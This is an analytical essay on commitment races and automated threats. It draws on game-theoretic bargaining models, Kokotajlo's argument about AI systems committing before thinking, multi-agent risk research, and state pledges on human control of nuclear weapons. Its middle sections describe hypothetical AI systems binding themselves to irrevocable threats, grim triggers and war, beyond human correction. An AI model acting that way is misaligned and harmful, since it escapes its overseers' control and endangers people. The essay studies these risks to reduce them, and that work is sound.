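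Forethought warns that if both sides know a temporary deal will soon expire, they might race to gain the strongest position for the next negotiation, and the existing deal could fall apart. Forethought is also fairly unsure whether anyone could enforce such a deal, although it is more hopeful than not. A power that became confident of winning would have a strong reason to break the deal.

### Threats without restraint

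The argument so far has assumed that when one party threatens first, the other believes that complying will keep it safe. Myerson (2018) explains in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence* that a threat deters less when this belief is weak, because its deterrent value is proportional to the probability of punishment after a provocation minus the probability of punishment without one.

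Suppose a state is 90% likely to attack an adversary that provokes it and 10% likely to attack one that doesn't. Provocation then raises the chance of attack by 80 percentage points. If the state is 60% likely to attack without provocation, provocation raises the chance by only 30 points. Now suppose an attack would inflict a loss of 10 on the adversary and the provocation is worth 5 to it. In the first case, provoking the state adds 8 to the adversary's expected losses, which is more than the 5 it gains, so the threat deters it. In the second case, provocation adds only 3, so the adversary goes ahead.

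The second state needs to convince the adversary that it will show restraint if nobody provokes it. Making punishment certain would not solve its problem, because the difference would rise only to 0.4. Myerson thinks that weak countries usually have more trouble making their threats credible, because fighting is so dangerous for them, while powerful countries have more trouble making their restraint credible. He adds that voters often value resolve more than restraint, perhaps because they trust their own leaders and overlook how much foreigners distrust them.

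Restraint may sometimes be enough without a threat. Myerson describes an adversary that acts only to punish an earlier attack and so keep its own deterrent credible. A credible promise not to attack again could remove the adversary's reason to act.

Some experimental evidence suggests that assurances matter. For *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans in March 2018 about an imaginary crisis set in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China threatens to put pressure on American forces in the region if the United States refuses.

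Cebul and colleagues randomly varied whether respondents read that China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether they read that China had kept to its 2020 territorial agreement with Vietnam or had since pressed Vietnam for more concessions. Respondents then advised the United States how to respond, on a four-point scale from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs. They also judged how likely China was to contest the American military presence if the United States refused, and how likely even if it gave in.

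A reputation for restraint made people more confident that China would leave American forces alone if the United States gave in. The difference was about a third of a point on a five-point scale. The reputation had no clear effect on whether they believed China's threat, and it made them about 13% less willing to resist the demand.

Chinese military superiority made the threat more believable and the assurance less so. The effect on the threat was about twice as large, and on balance respondents became less willing to resist. Cebul and colleagues point out that more power could instead make people more willing to resist if they already found the threat highly believable, because it would then mainly make the assurance less believable.

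The participants were ordinary citizens answering questions about an invented crisis, so officials might react differently in a real one. The experiment also provides no direct evidence about races, because neither side could choose when to commit. But the results suggest that a coercer can gain from restraint without weakening its threat.

Building a reputation for restraint can take a long time. In the experiment, China had kept its agreement with Vietnam for five years. Schelling, whom Cebul and colleagues quote, thought the assurance behind a compellent threat was especially hard to demonstrate in advance without a long record of keeping such promises. With a deterrent threat, the threatener has not yet attacked, which helps make its restraint believable. A party that rushes to make a compellent threat may therefore fail even if it is first, because the target expects more demands if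 it gives in.

Keeping a promise once may not be enough either. Cebul and colleagues give the example of Libya, which sought and received American assurances against regime change and dismantled its early nuclear programme after 2003. In 2011 the United States intervened militarily against the Libyan government, arguably breaking its word. That gives other governments reason to doubt similar assurances.

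### Is the asymmetry true by definition?

Someone who thinks that only threats reward haste could reply, as with the promise to cooperate only 40% of the time, that restraint with a demand attached is really a threat. A state that commits to cutting 3 units and no more is telling its rival to cut the other 7 or face the consequences. If it instead commits to cutting at least 3, the two states might still agree to cut 5 each, in which case the commitment changes nothing. Or the rival might treat those 3 units as settled and agree only to split the remaining 7. The first state would then cut 6.5 and its rival 3.5, for a first-mover advantage of −3. So the state is rewarded for refusing to cut more than 3, not for promising to cut 3.

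This distinction is reasonable but easy to abuse. If any commitment that rewards haste counts as a threat, then the claim that only threats reward haste is true by definition, and no example could refute it.

The country in the table that commits to cutting 2 units is a harder case. It makes no demand and will cut 2 units whatever the other country does. The other country cuts 5 because that is now its best option, not because of a threat. Cutting 2 units shows some restraint compared with cutting none, yet the first country gains 10.5 by committing first.

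A defender of the asymmetry might answer that this isn't restraint, because the country would have cut 4 units if nobody had committed. A fairer test is to compare a commitment with what the party would otherwise have done. In the emissions example, a country that commits to cutting more than 4 units does worse than if its rival had made that commitment first, and a country that commits to cutting less than 4 does better. The asymmetry therefore holds in this example without being built into the definition of restraint.

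The same test gives a different result for the price-setting firms in van Damme and Hurkens's model. With the numbers used earlier, both firms charge about 83 and earn 6,944 if neither commits. If one firm first commits to charging 70, the other's best reply is to charge 78. The first firm earns 6,468, which is more than its rival's 6,084 but less than it would have earned without committing. Neither firm therefore has a reason to start a race with an aggressive commitment, because its rival would respond by lowering its own price. In the emissions example, by contrast, a country that cuts less gets its rival to cut more.

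To predict a race, then, it helps to know how each party would respond to the other's commitment and whether both commitments can be kept. The kind of commitment still matters because it affects how likely the commitments are to conflict. Parties that make compellent threats can easily demand incompatible things, but two parties that each promise at least some restraint can always both keep their promises.

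## Is the race what makes automated commitment dangerous?

Kokotajlo thinks commitment races are dangerous because they push AI systems to bind themselves before they have thought enough. A rival view is that binding a machine to do harm is dangerous even if nobody hurried. Slowing the race is the priority if Kokotajlo is right, but it would help only a little if the rival view is right, and people should then avoid automating threats at all.

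### Committing before thinking

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo calls agents that choose purely by expected consequences both bullies and cowards, because they make threats that might work and give in to credible ones. His argument then runs as follows:

1. An agent that learns of another's commitment adapts to it, so whoever commits first largely controls what the other does.
2. Each agent therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has done.
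3. Each also wants to learn and think more before doing anything drastic, but the wish to be first makes it commit much sooner than would be best.
4. Agents that commit this early, in ignorance of each other, may lock in an outcome that is disastrous for everyone.

Kokotajlo compares the third step to the centipede game, in which two players alternate between turns, each choosing to take the larger share of a growing pot or pass. Both do better if they keep passing for a while, but each would like to take the larger share just before the other does.

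The third step can cause harm even if the two commitments never collide. Suppose two AI systems in a game of Chicken can each commit today or think for a month first. The first to commit gets 4. The other sees this at once, yields and gets 2. If both choose the same time, each is equally likely to be first. A commitment made today has a 1% chance of containing a mistake that lowers its maker's payoff by 50, or 0.5 on average. Thinking for a month removes all mistakes. The table shows one system's expected payoffs.

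| | Rival thinks first | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Think first | 3 | 2 |
| Rush | 3.5 | 2.75 |

Each system does better by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush and get 2.75 instead of 3. The difference is small, but it comes entirely from a 1% chance that the system that commits first will lose 50.

If the chance of a mistake were 5%, rushing would be worse whatever the rival did. At 3%, a system would do better to rush only if it expected its rival to rush. Whether the systems race therefore depends on how likely they think a mistake is, and a system that has not thought for long may judge this badly.

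One objection is that even a person can foresee this disaster, so a powerful AI system would surely choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that AI systems might not be as smart as people in every relevant way when they commit. Even if they were wiser, they might make mistakes nobody has anticipated.

Another objection is that an AI system that falls for this argument would fall for many other silly arguments about acting before it is too late, and so could not hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes so but would not count on it. In the example above, the argument isn't silly, because rushing is the better choice for each system.

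*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that an AI system could escape a rival's influence by not simulating the rival until it had committed. Its author then became less certain, because this assumed that both parties could think clearly about what to commit to, and a few days later claimed more modestly that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating to disaster. So even if a system can safely ignore its rival, it still needs time to choose its commitment well.

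Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, so it is not obvious that AI systems would do worse. Kokotajlo gives five reasons for concern:

- AI systems could easily bind themselves to devastating commitments, such as a "grim trigger" that punishes a single offence for ever.
- Others would find these commitments easier to believe, especially if they could observe a system's reasoning and so rule out a bluff.
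- Some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against than people are.
- Reputation may restrain them less. A child may refuse to give a bully lunch money because giving in would invite more bullying. This matters less if a single threat is devastating, or if a system doesn't expect to meet other powerful agents who would exploit its weakness.
- People do sometimes make brutal threats and fight costly wars, especially under anarchy, and AI systems should be less likely to do so than people, not equally likely.

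The first four reasons would make AI threats dangerous even if only one system could make them. They also encourage haste, because being first is more valuable when a threat is more powerful or believable. Kokotajlo argues that the stakes are high enough to justify much more thought about preventing disastrous commitments, but does not claim that such commitments are the default outcome.

### Two ideas of fairness

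Kokotajlo gives an example in which two AI systems both mean to be fair. They think briefly about game theory and then bind themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

He gives no numbers, but a simple case shows how the two standards can conflict. Suppose systems A and B can divide 10 units, B can have at most 5, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, so each gets 5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have got. That maximum is 10 for A and 5 for B, so each gets two thirds of it, about 6.67 for A and 3.33 for B.

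If A adopts the Kalai-Smorodinsky standard and B adopts the Nash standard, A claims 6.67 and B claims 5. Their claims add up to 11.67, but they have only 10 to divide. Each regards the other's claim as bullying, so both are committed to punishing the other. If each loses 20 units in the resulting war, that is far more than the 1.67 they disagreed about.

The same two standards do not always conflict. If A had adopted the Nash standard and B the Kalai-Smorodinsky standard, A would have claimed 5 and B 3.33, leaving 1.67 units unclaimed. The war happens only if each system holds the standard that favours it. Each may have chosen its standard on that basis, since a system that commits in order to bargain better has a reason to choose whichever respectable standard gives it more.

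It isn't clear that more thought would have prevented the war. B's limit makes no difference under the Nash standard, because an equal split does not exceed it, but it does matter under the other standard, because B could never have hoped for more than 5. Both views are reasonable, and A and B might still have disagreed after thinking for years.

With more time, the two systems might have foreseen the disagreement and chosen a milder response. If each had committed only to refusing an unfair deal, they would have lost the 10 units but avoided the war. Haste may explain why they overlooked this option, but the war also required severe punishments that neither system could call off. The example doesn't show how often such claims would conflict.

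### Binding a machine to do harm

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) start from the power to commit, which they call "dual-use". Their report for the Cooperative AI Foundation covers many ways groups of AI systems could cause harm, and mentions the commitment race only as something that could make an existing problem worse.

They think AI systems could make some valuable commitments that people can't. For example, an AI system could bind itself to erase any private information that someone gives it, whereas people and organisations cannot reliably forget things. But an AI system that can make credible commitments may also be able to make credible threats.

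One example is ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. A hacker who could credibly commit to restoring the data after payment would make more money from the extortion, even with no rival to beat. AI-controlled weapons might also make coercion more common, because people could use them to back up threats with complicated demands.

Hammond and colleagues are also concerned about commitments that are too rigid or simply mistaken. An automated threat could be disastrous if, for example, a nuclear submarine's warning system gave a false alarm. Yet a threat may be credible only if people can't intervene, which gives the threatener a reason to delegate it to an AI system. A threatener with no rival to race has this reason too, so slowing the race would not remove it.

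They describe the Soviet Perimeter system for automatic nuclear retaliation and an accident during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system but decided to trust it.

Nobody was racing to make a threat in this case, so it supports the view that automation can be dangerous by itself. The operators could have stopped the system, so the case is a poor example of an irrevocable commitment. But it shows that a human override may not help much if people have only a minute to use it and tend to trust the machine.

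An automated threat can be dangerous even without a race. In an invented example, a state connects its missiles to sensors along its border and announces that they will fire if the sensors detect an invasion. The neighbouring state makes no threats and never invades, but each year there is a 1% chance that a fault will fire the missiles anyway.

The chance of getting through 30 years without a false trigger is 0.99^30, or about 74%. The state therefore has about a 26% chance of attacking a peaceful neighbour, even with no rival commitment and no race. Over 69 years, a false trigger is slightly more likely than not.

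This assumes that the yearly risk stays the same and that a fault in one year does not affect the chance of one in the next. Good maintenance could reduce the risk, and ageing equipment could increase it. If human operators caught nine false alarms out of ten, the risk over 30 years would fall to about 3%. If they trusted the system too much and caught only half, it would still be about 14%.

### Removing one element at a time

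Now suppose the neighbour has a similar system and both states claim the same island. Each has set its missiles to fire if the other lands troops there, and neither can call off an attack. The table shows what happens if one element of this situation is removed.

| Element removed | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| None | Both states land troops and trigger each other's missiles, or a fault triggers them |
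| The rival's commitment | The remaining system can still attack because of a fault |
| Irrevocability | Both dangers remain, but people may be able to stop an attack |
| The threats | One state may exploit the other's restraint, or a promise of restraint may fail |

Removing the rival's commitment prevents the two commitments from colliding. It also reduces the risk of a false trigger, but not to zero. If two systems each have an independent 1% chance per year of firing by mistake, the chance that at least one does so within 30 years is about 45%. With only one system, it is 26%.

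If commitments could be revoked, people could prevent either kind of disaster, as long as they had enough time. In the "flash crash" of 2010, which Hammond and colleagues also discuss, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while trading algorithms exploited temporary imbalances. Trading could stop for a while, but an attack may leave no time to intervene. A state may also refuse to keep its commitment revocable if that weakens its threat.

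A failure has different effects when the systems make no threats. Suppose that each state instead has a system that keeps its missiles locked as long as sensors show that the other state's are locked too. This conditional restraint can fail in two ways. If one state's sensors fail to detect that the other has unlocked its missiles, the other can exploit the first state's restraint. If the sensors wrongly report an unlocking, the system unlocks the first state's missiles, breaking that state's promise.

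A broken promise could alarm the neighbour and start a crisis, but people would still have to decide whether to fire. With an automated threat, the same kind of sensor error leads directly to an attack.

Being exploited can also do great harm, especially if a state cannot withdraw its restraint. Suppose a mistaken attack does 1,000 units of harm and each year of exploitation does 10. Exploitation does 10 units of harm if people notice it and end it within a year, but 300 if they can't end it for 30 years. A state that could not defend itself might lose everything, and exploitation could then be as bad for that state as a mistaken attack.

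Hammond and colleagues likewise warn that others may adapt to an inflexible cooperative commitment and exploit it. Their lighthearted example is the restaurant chain Red Lobster, whose "Endless Shrimp" offer some people blamed for its bankruptcy.

Some restraint commitments remove the harmful option. Patell and Guest call these "foreclosure guarantees" and distinguish them from costly signals, which use costs to convey information about a state's intentions or to change its incentives. If a state dismantles its missiles, a sensor error cannot fire them. But the state then has less to defend itself with, so the commitment that best protects its neighbour may also put the state at the most risk.

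Getting rid of commitments altogether would not be safe either, because a lack of believable restraint can be dangerous. Hammond and colleagues mention the hypothesis, which is contested, that German fear of Russia's growing power was a major cause of the First World War. If Russia had been able to commit credibly not to expand its influence, Germany might have seen alternatives to war.

### What a race adds

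Someone who worries mainly about the race can accept all of this and reply that a race makes the other dangers worse. Parties in a race may make more commitments, make them sooner and test them less.

Suppose that careful testing would reduce the yearly chance of a false trigger from 1% to 0.1%. The risks then look like this:

- One tested system has about a 3% chance of a false trigger in 30 years.
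- With two tested systems, the chance that at least one misfires is about 6%.
- With two untested systems, it is about 45%.
- If the two states also install their untested systems ten years sooner, it is about 55% over the resulting 40 years.

In this example the lack of testing matters most, because one untested system is much more dangerous than two tested ones. These figures leave out the risk that the two commitments will collide. Hammond and colleagues add that in a complex network, commitments triggered by a few agents could cascade and do far more damage. A race that added many commitments at once would give people less time to find out which ones could trigger others.

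This is a good reason to slow a race, but it doesn't show that the race is the source of the danger. A state might skip tests because they are expensive or because it is overconfident. It might also remove human control to make a threat more believable, even if no other state can threaten it. Even if a government had prevented a race, it could still use one of these systems to threaten a neighbour.

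A ban on automated attacks would not solve every problem that a race to commit can cause. Two AI systems negotiating a trade might each rush to commit to a price that the other has ruled out, and so lose a profitable deal, although nobody would get hurt. The race adds most to the danger when the parties are committing to severe punishments, but those punishments would be dangerous even without a race.

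Little of this has been tested on AI systems. Kokotajlo's argument is theoretical, and the 2003 accident involved a much simpler machine that its operators could override. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that agents with the power to commit were not yet widespread, and recommended early studies to demonstrate the risks. They also suggested research on agents that can renegotiate their commitments fairly when circumstances change. Renegotiation could make mistakes easier to correct, whether or not a race caused them.

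### What states have pledged

Hammond and colleagues recommend limiting which commitments AI systems can make, and keeping humans in the loop where the stakes are high. Governments have partly accepted this in principle for nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp describe "modest progress". The United States had already committed to human control, and in November 2024 China publicly agreed with it that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons.

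In December 2025, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. According to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singapore international studies school RSIS, 118 states voted for the resolution, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

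A state that did not support the resolution may still support human control. The United States voted against it despite its earlier commitment. India abstained, but in October 2026 its representative told a UN committee that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the wider military use of AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says both sides agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. In the more general Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to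 ensure that AI "remains under human control".

According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side had explained how this would work by 28 November. Trump and Xi also issued a joint declaration with President Putin on the day they met. The text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), includes a plan for talks on reducing nuclear risks but does not mention AI or human control.

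Governments have been cautious about broader limits too. At a summit on military AI in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a non-binding pledge that affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, and the United States and China were not among them. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, says in Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use* that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible restrictions but don't want to limit themselves more than their adversaries do.

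The pledges on human control would rule out a system that launches nuclear weapons with no human decision, but they would not stop a leader from rushing to make a nuclear threat. They also do not guarantee that the person in control has enough time or information to reject a false alarm. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into working safeguards. The operators in 2003 already had the authority to override their system, so a useful safeguard would have to make operators more likely to use that authority.

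## How often rival commitments collide

A race to commit does the most damage when both sides bind themselves to incompatible positions. If one side sees the other's commitment before making its own, it may give way and accept a lopsided deal.

In Schelling's bargaining by letter, the two people reach a deal if the first letter arrives before the other person has signed their own, but not if the letters cross.

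How often the letters cross depends on how long the post takes compared with the gap between the two signatures. Suppose each person signs at a random moment during the same ten days:

- If the post takes an hour, the letters cross less than 1% of the time.
- If it takes two days, they cross 36% of the time.
- If it takes five days, they cross 75% of the time.

Now suppose the post takes two days, but both people are so afraid of being second that they sign within the first two days. Their letters will then always cross. Faster post would not help if people signed proportionally sooner in response.

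Schelling thought a party could gain from not understanding how the other side makes its commitments. If the other side knows that the party doesn't understand, it also knows that only its own restraint can prevent a stalemate.

### Attempts that may fail

People who know that their letters may cross might decide not to sign. Vincent Crawford put Schelling's idea into a formal model in 1982, and Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen built on it in 2008. Miettinen (2022), in *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, a chapter in Karagözoğlu and Hyndman's collection *Bargaining*, describes the later model. It works like this:

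1. Two parties have to divide a pie of size 1. At the same time, each either stays flexible or pays a small cost to try to bind itself to a minimum share.
2. Each attempt succeeds with probability q, whatever happens to the other one. A party whose attempt succeeds cannot accept less than the share it chose.
3. If both succeed and their shares add up to more than 1, both get nothing.
4. If only one succeeds, it gets its share and the other party gets the rest.
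5. If neither succeeds, they divide the pie as they would have without commitments.

If each party's attempt to commit succeeds with probability q, where q is below 1, and the cost is small enough, both parties try to commit to demanding the whole pie. Conflict follows if both succeed, which happens with probability q².

For example, suppose q is 0.8 and the parties split the pie evenly if neither is bound. The table shows a party's expected payoff before subtracting the cost of attempting to commit.

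| | Rival attempts | Rival abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Abstain | 0.10 | 0.50 |

If both parties attempt to commit, each has a 16% chance of getting the whole pie because only its own attempt succeeds, and a 4% chance of getting half because both attempts fail. Its average share is therefore 0.16 + 0.02 = 0.18. If it abstains while its rival attempts, it gets half only when the rival fails, for an average of 0.10. If it attempts while its rival abstains, it gets an average of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90.

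Attempting a commitment is therefore better whatever the rival does, provided that the attempt itself takes less than 0.08 from a party's payoff. If both attempt, they have a 64% chance of conflict and each expects at most 0.18, whereas each would have got 0.50 if neither had tried. The choice to attempt a commitment is therefore itself a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The danger of conflict does not deter the parties, because a party that makes no commitment still gets nothing if its rival's commitment succeeds. Miettinen explains that the more aggressive the rival's commitment, the less a party gains by avoiding conflict.

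The example fits the model only if the cost is above zero and below 0.08, and both parties know how large the pie is and how likely attempts are to succeed. It also requires that neither party can back out once it is bound, which means a collision destroys the whole pie. The example treats every extra slice as equally valuable, however much a party already has.

### Why nobody settles for half

Suppose a party binds itself to accept no less than half. Against a flexible rival, it gets half, as it would have without the commitment. Against a rival bound to accept no less than 0.6, it gets nothing, whereas a flexible party would have got 0.4. Binding itself to half never gets it more than staying flexible, and the attempt itself leaves it worse off. Binding itself to less than half is no better.

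It may seem reckless to demand the whole pie instead of, say, 0.7. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, restates the argument for doing so. Once it is clear that no rival will commit to half or less, a party that is thinking of demanding 0.7 has a better option. It can demand everything with a probability of 70% and otherwise stay flexible. If attempts always succeed, the two options compare as follows:

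- Against a flexible rival, demanding 0.7 earns 0.7. The mixture earns 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.
- Against a rival bound to 0.6, demanding 0.7 earns nothing. The mixture earns 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.

The mixture also costs less on average because the party pays for an attempt only 70% of the time. The same reasoning rules out every other demand between half the pie and all of it.

The 2008 model only has floors on a party's share, but the example is easy to extend to a restraint commitment, which would be a ceiling. A party that binds itself never to ask for more than half gets 0.10 if its rival attempts and 0.50 if its rival abstains, just as it would by abstaining. Showing the rival this commitment first does not help, because the rival still expects 0.90 from trying to take everything, and the restrained party then gets 0.10. If the rival had made the same commitment first, the party could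 have got 0.90, so the first-mover advantage is −0.80.

### When attempts never fail

If q is 1, a party facing a rival who is certain to demand everything gets nothing whether or not it attempts a commitment, so it would rather save the cost. There are then three possible outcomes. Either party can take the whole pie while the other stays flexible, or both can randomize their choices.

Suppose the pie is worth 1 and an attempt lowers a party's payoff by 0.01. In the third outcome, each party attempts 98% of the time, so they end up in conflict about 96% of the time. A party that attempts wins the whole pie only when the other abstains, which happens 2% of the time, so its average payoff is 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01. A party that abstains gets half the pie in those same cases, which also averages 0.01, so neither party has a reason to change.

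A slight improvement in reliability can therefore have a large effect. With the same cost and a 97% chance of success, both parties attempt commitment and conflict occurs 94% of the time. If attempts never fail, the parties can avoid conflict altogether, but only if both know which of them will give way, which the model does not determine. Miettinen doubts that nearly perfect commitments are any more likely in practice than perfect ones.

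The cost of attempting also matters more than its size suggests. Suppose q is 0.8 again and both parties try to bind themselves to half. A party that tried for the whole pie instead would expect only 0.26, because its rival would usually be unable to yield. Trying to bind itself to half therefore protects each party. But since the other is asking only for half, each could avoid the cost by staying flexible. Once one does, the other can expect 0.90 from trying to take everything.

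Modest claims can survive if making them carries no penalty, as in Crawford's model. There, both parties state their demands, and if these are incompatible, each party learns its own cost of revoking its demand, which is prohibitive with probability q and otherwise zero. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, analyses a version of this model and finds that conflict with probability q² is always possible but is unavoidable only if q is below one half.

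To see why, suppose a party expects its rival to demand half and considers demanding everything. There are four cases:

- If only the rival can back down, the party gets 1.
- If only the party itself can back down, it gets half.
- If both can, suppose that the greedier party does, so it again gets half.
- If neither can, both get nothing.

On average the party gets 0.5 + 0.5q − q². At q = 0.4 this is 0.54, so demanding everything is worthwhile. At q = 0.8 it is only 0.26, and both parties may settle for half. But if each expects the other to demand everything, both may do so and fight 64% of the time. So the 64% in the earlier example is a firm prediction only if making a modest claim carries some penalty.

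### When a party can back down

Dutta's main objection to the 2008 model is that it fixes the chance of a successful commitment in advance, however large the demand. In practice, a larger demand gives the other side less reason to back down.

Suppose a rival has demanded half and would lose 0.1 by retreating, and a deadlock is worth nothing. If a party demands 0.6, the rival does better to retreat, which leaves it with 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A demand of 0.95 strengthens the rival's commitment, because retreating would then leave it with 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, so it stands firm.

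In Dutta's model, the cost of revoking a demand can take any value in a range. After stating their demands, both parties learn these costs almost exactly. If both face the same cost, deadlock never occurs in equilibrium. When their demands conflict, either the cost is too high for anyone to back down or the party that asked for substantially more gives way. Each party therefore prefers to ask for less than the other.

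When the two costs are independent, deadlock is possible only if costs fall below some level more often than they would if every value were equally likely. Demanding the whole pie is never an equilibrium in this version.

Two leaders who announce their demands in public may be in a similar position, because voters can punish a leader who retreats. Dutta's example is a dispute in India between the campaigner Anna Hazare and the government over an anti-corruption bill. Neither side could be sure how the public would react. Hazare drew enormous support and would have lost credibility by giving in, while the government had less to lose. Both sides saw this from polls and rallies, and the government backed down.

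The case shows how a public commitment can succeed without a lasting deadlock, but one example is little evidence of how often this happens. Schelling noticed that public commitments can also lead to a stalemate, and that if both sides fear this, they may agree to negotiate in secret.

In a later model, from Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (2023), two parties make new demands in each period until they reach a deal. A party loses more by conceding the further it has to retreat, and both parties lose by waiting. In equilibrium, neither party concedes after making an excessive demand, because it would have done better to ask for less at the start. The parties either make demands that fit together exactly or stay deadlocked until the next period.

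Dutta finds that bargainers who know each other well agree at once. Dutta models this familiarity by assuming that they will abandon a plan if both prefer another. As the losses from conceding grow very large, only one division remains possible, and it depends on how patient the parties are and how much each would lose by conceding. In other equilibria, the parties start with extreme demands and soften them over time.

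High revocation costs therefore do not always mean frequent conflict. They can also make both parties careful about what they ask for.

### Short commitments, precedents and majority votes

A deadlock does less harm if the commitments behind it wear off. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), two negotiators first commit to incompatible offers and then wait for one of the commitments to decay. They lose time instead of everything they were bargaining over. The faster commitments decay, the more equal the eventual deal.

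If each of two commitments has a 10% chance of lapsing in any month, there is a 19% chance each month that at least one will lapse, and the average wait for the first lapse is a little over five months. If each has a 50% chance, the average wait is about six weeks.

Commitments that are visible and last for only one round need not collide. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2015) study two parties who take turns making proposals and can both commit before each one. Suppose they are dividing a pie worth 1, and if they fail to agree this round, they will split it evenly later, when it is worth 10% less. Each can then expect 0.45 by waiting. Without commitments, the proposer offers 0.45 and keeps 0.55. With commitments, the other party commits to accepting no less than 0.55, and the proposer settles for 0.45.

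In sequential bargaining, the proposer gains nothing by committing, so it avoids the cost by not committing, and no collision occurs. The responder has the advantage, but *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlass and Miettinen, 2025) found that responders in an experiment exploited it less than theory predicts.

Parties who meet repeatedly also have to think about precedents. In Pei's model, two parties divide a new pie in each period, and if neither commits, they repeat the last division. A party that gives way once may therefore keep getting a smaller share. For example, a party that accepts 0.3 instead of its usual half loses 0.2 in that period and in every later one until the division changes. After two periods it has lost 0.4, more than the 0.3 it would have given up by refusing to yield the first time.

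These higher stakes need not cause more fighting. Pei shows that if the parties are patient and lose little by making a commitment, there are equilibria in which both commit to demanding half the pie in almost every period. Each party occasionally demands everything, which gives the other a reason to keep making its modest commitment despite the small loss. If precedents played no role, neither party would ever commit to demanding less than the whole pie. Pei doesn't show that the parties will reach these fair equilibria, and there are worse ones too.

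With more than two parties, the voting rule matters. If any two demands are incompatible and each party has an even chance of binding itself, commitments collide 25% of the time with two parties, 81% with five, and about 99% with ten.

Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, model negotiations among several parties whose commitments last for one round. If everyone has to agree, there is always an equilibrium with inefficient delay. An equilibrium without delay exists only if there are few enough parties and their commitments are reliable enough. But if a proposal can pass with even one party opposed, none of the equilibria they study involve delay.

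Under majority rule, the others can leave out a party that demands too much. When NATO needed every member's consent to admit Finland and Sweden, the Turkish president could use a public announcement to press for concessions. A majority rule would have weakened his position. It cannot help when two rivals bargain alone, because any deal between them needs both.

### What automation would change

Automation could make commitments easier to create, more reliable, harder to revoke, and either more or less visible. Some of these changes would make collisions more frequent, and others would make them less frequent.

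In the 2008 model, raising the chance that an attempt to commit succeeds from 80% to 95% raises the chance of conflict from 64% to 90% and lowers each party's expected share from 0.18 to about 0.05. But if parties lose nothing by making modest claims, as in Crawford's model, reliable commitments also make it easier to defend half the pie. An AI system that could commit reliably might therefore collide with its rivals more or less often, depending on which claims it makes.

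Cheaper commitments would probably spread to smaller disputes. At q = 0.8, attempting a commitment is worthwhile only if it costs less than 8% of what is at stake. Few people would pay a lawyer to draw up a binding commitment for a $100 deal, where the limit is $8. An AI system that only had to change a few lines of code might commit itself on every purchase.

If the two rivals are copies of the same AI system, their attempts may succeed or fail together. If they always do, and the chance of success is still 80%, two copies that both make an attempt collide 80% of the time instead of 64%. But neither can succeed alone, so each expects 0.10, no more than it would get by abstaining. Since attempting also reduces a copy's payoff, one of them would do better to hold back, though each would prefer, as in Chicken, that the other did so.

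Visibility has a clearer effect. Suppose one party is faster, and the slower one sees whether the first attempt succeeded. The slower party gives way if it did and otherwise makes its own attempt. The table compares this with the case where neither party sees what the other has done, again with q = 0.8 and before costs.

| | Faster party | Slower party | Lost through conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sees the other's attempt | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
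| Slower party sees the first result | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0 |

Visibility prevents every collision, but the faster party gets everything that conflict would have destroyed. The slower party gains only what it would have lost on the attempts it no longer makes. The first-mover advantage is 0.64, so a party with an even chance of being faster would give up as much as 0.32 to be certain of it. Reliable commitments would thus cause more collisions if nobody could see them, and would favour whoever can threaten fastest if they were instantly visible.

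AI systems might not be able to see each other's commitments in time, even if messages travel instantly, because each system has to check that its rival is really bound. Leskelä's survey found serious weaknesses in every method for checking this. If the slower party could verify a successful commitment soon enough in only half of cases, and otherwise went ahead with its own attempt, the chance of conflict would be 32%.

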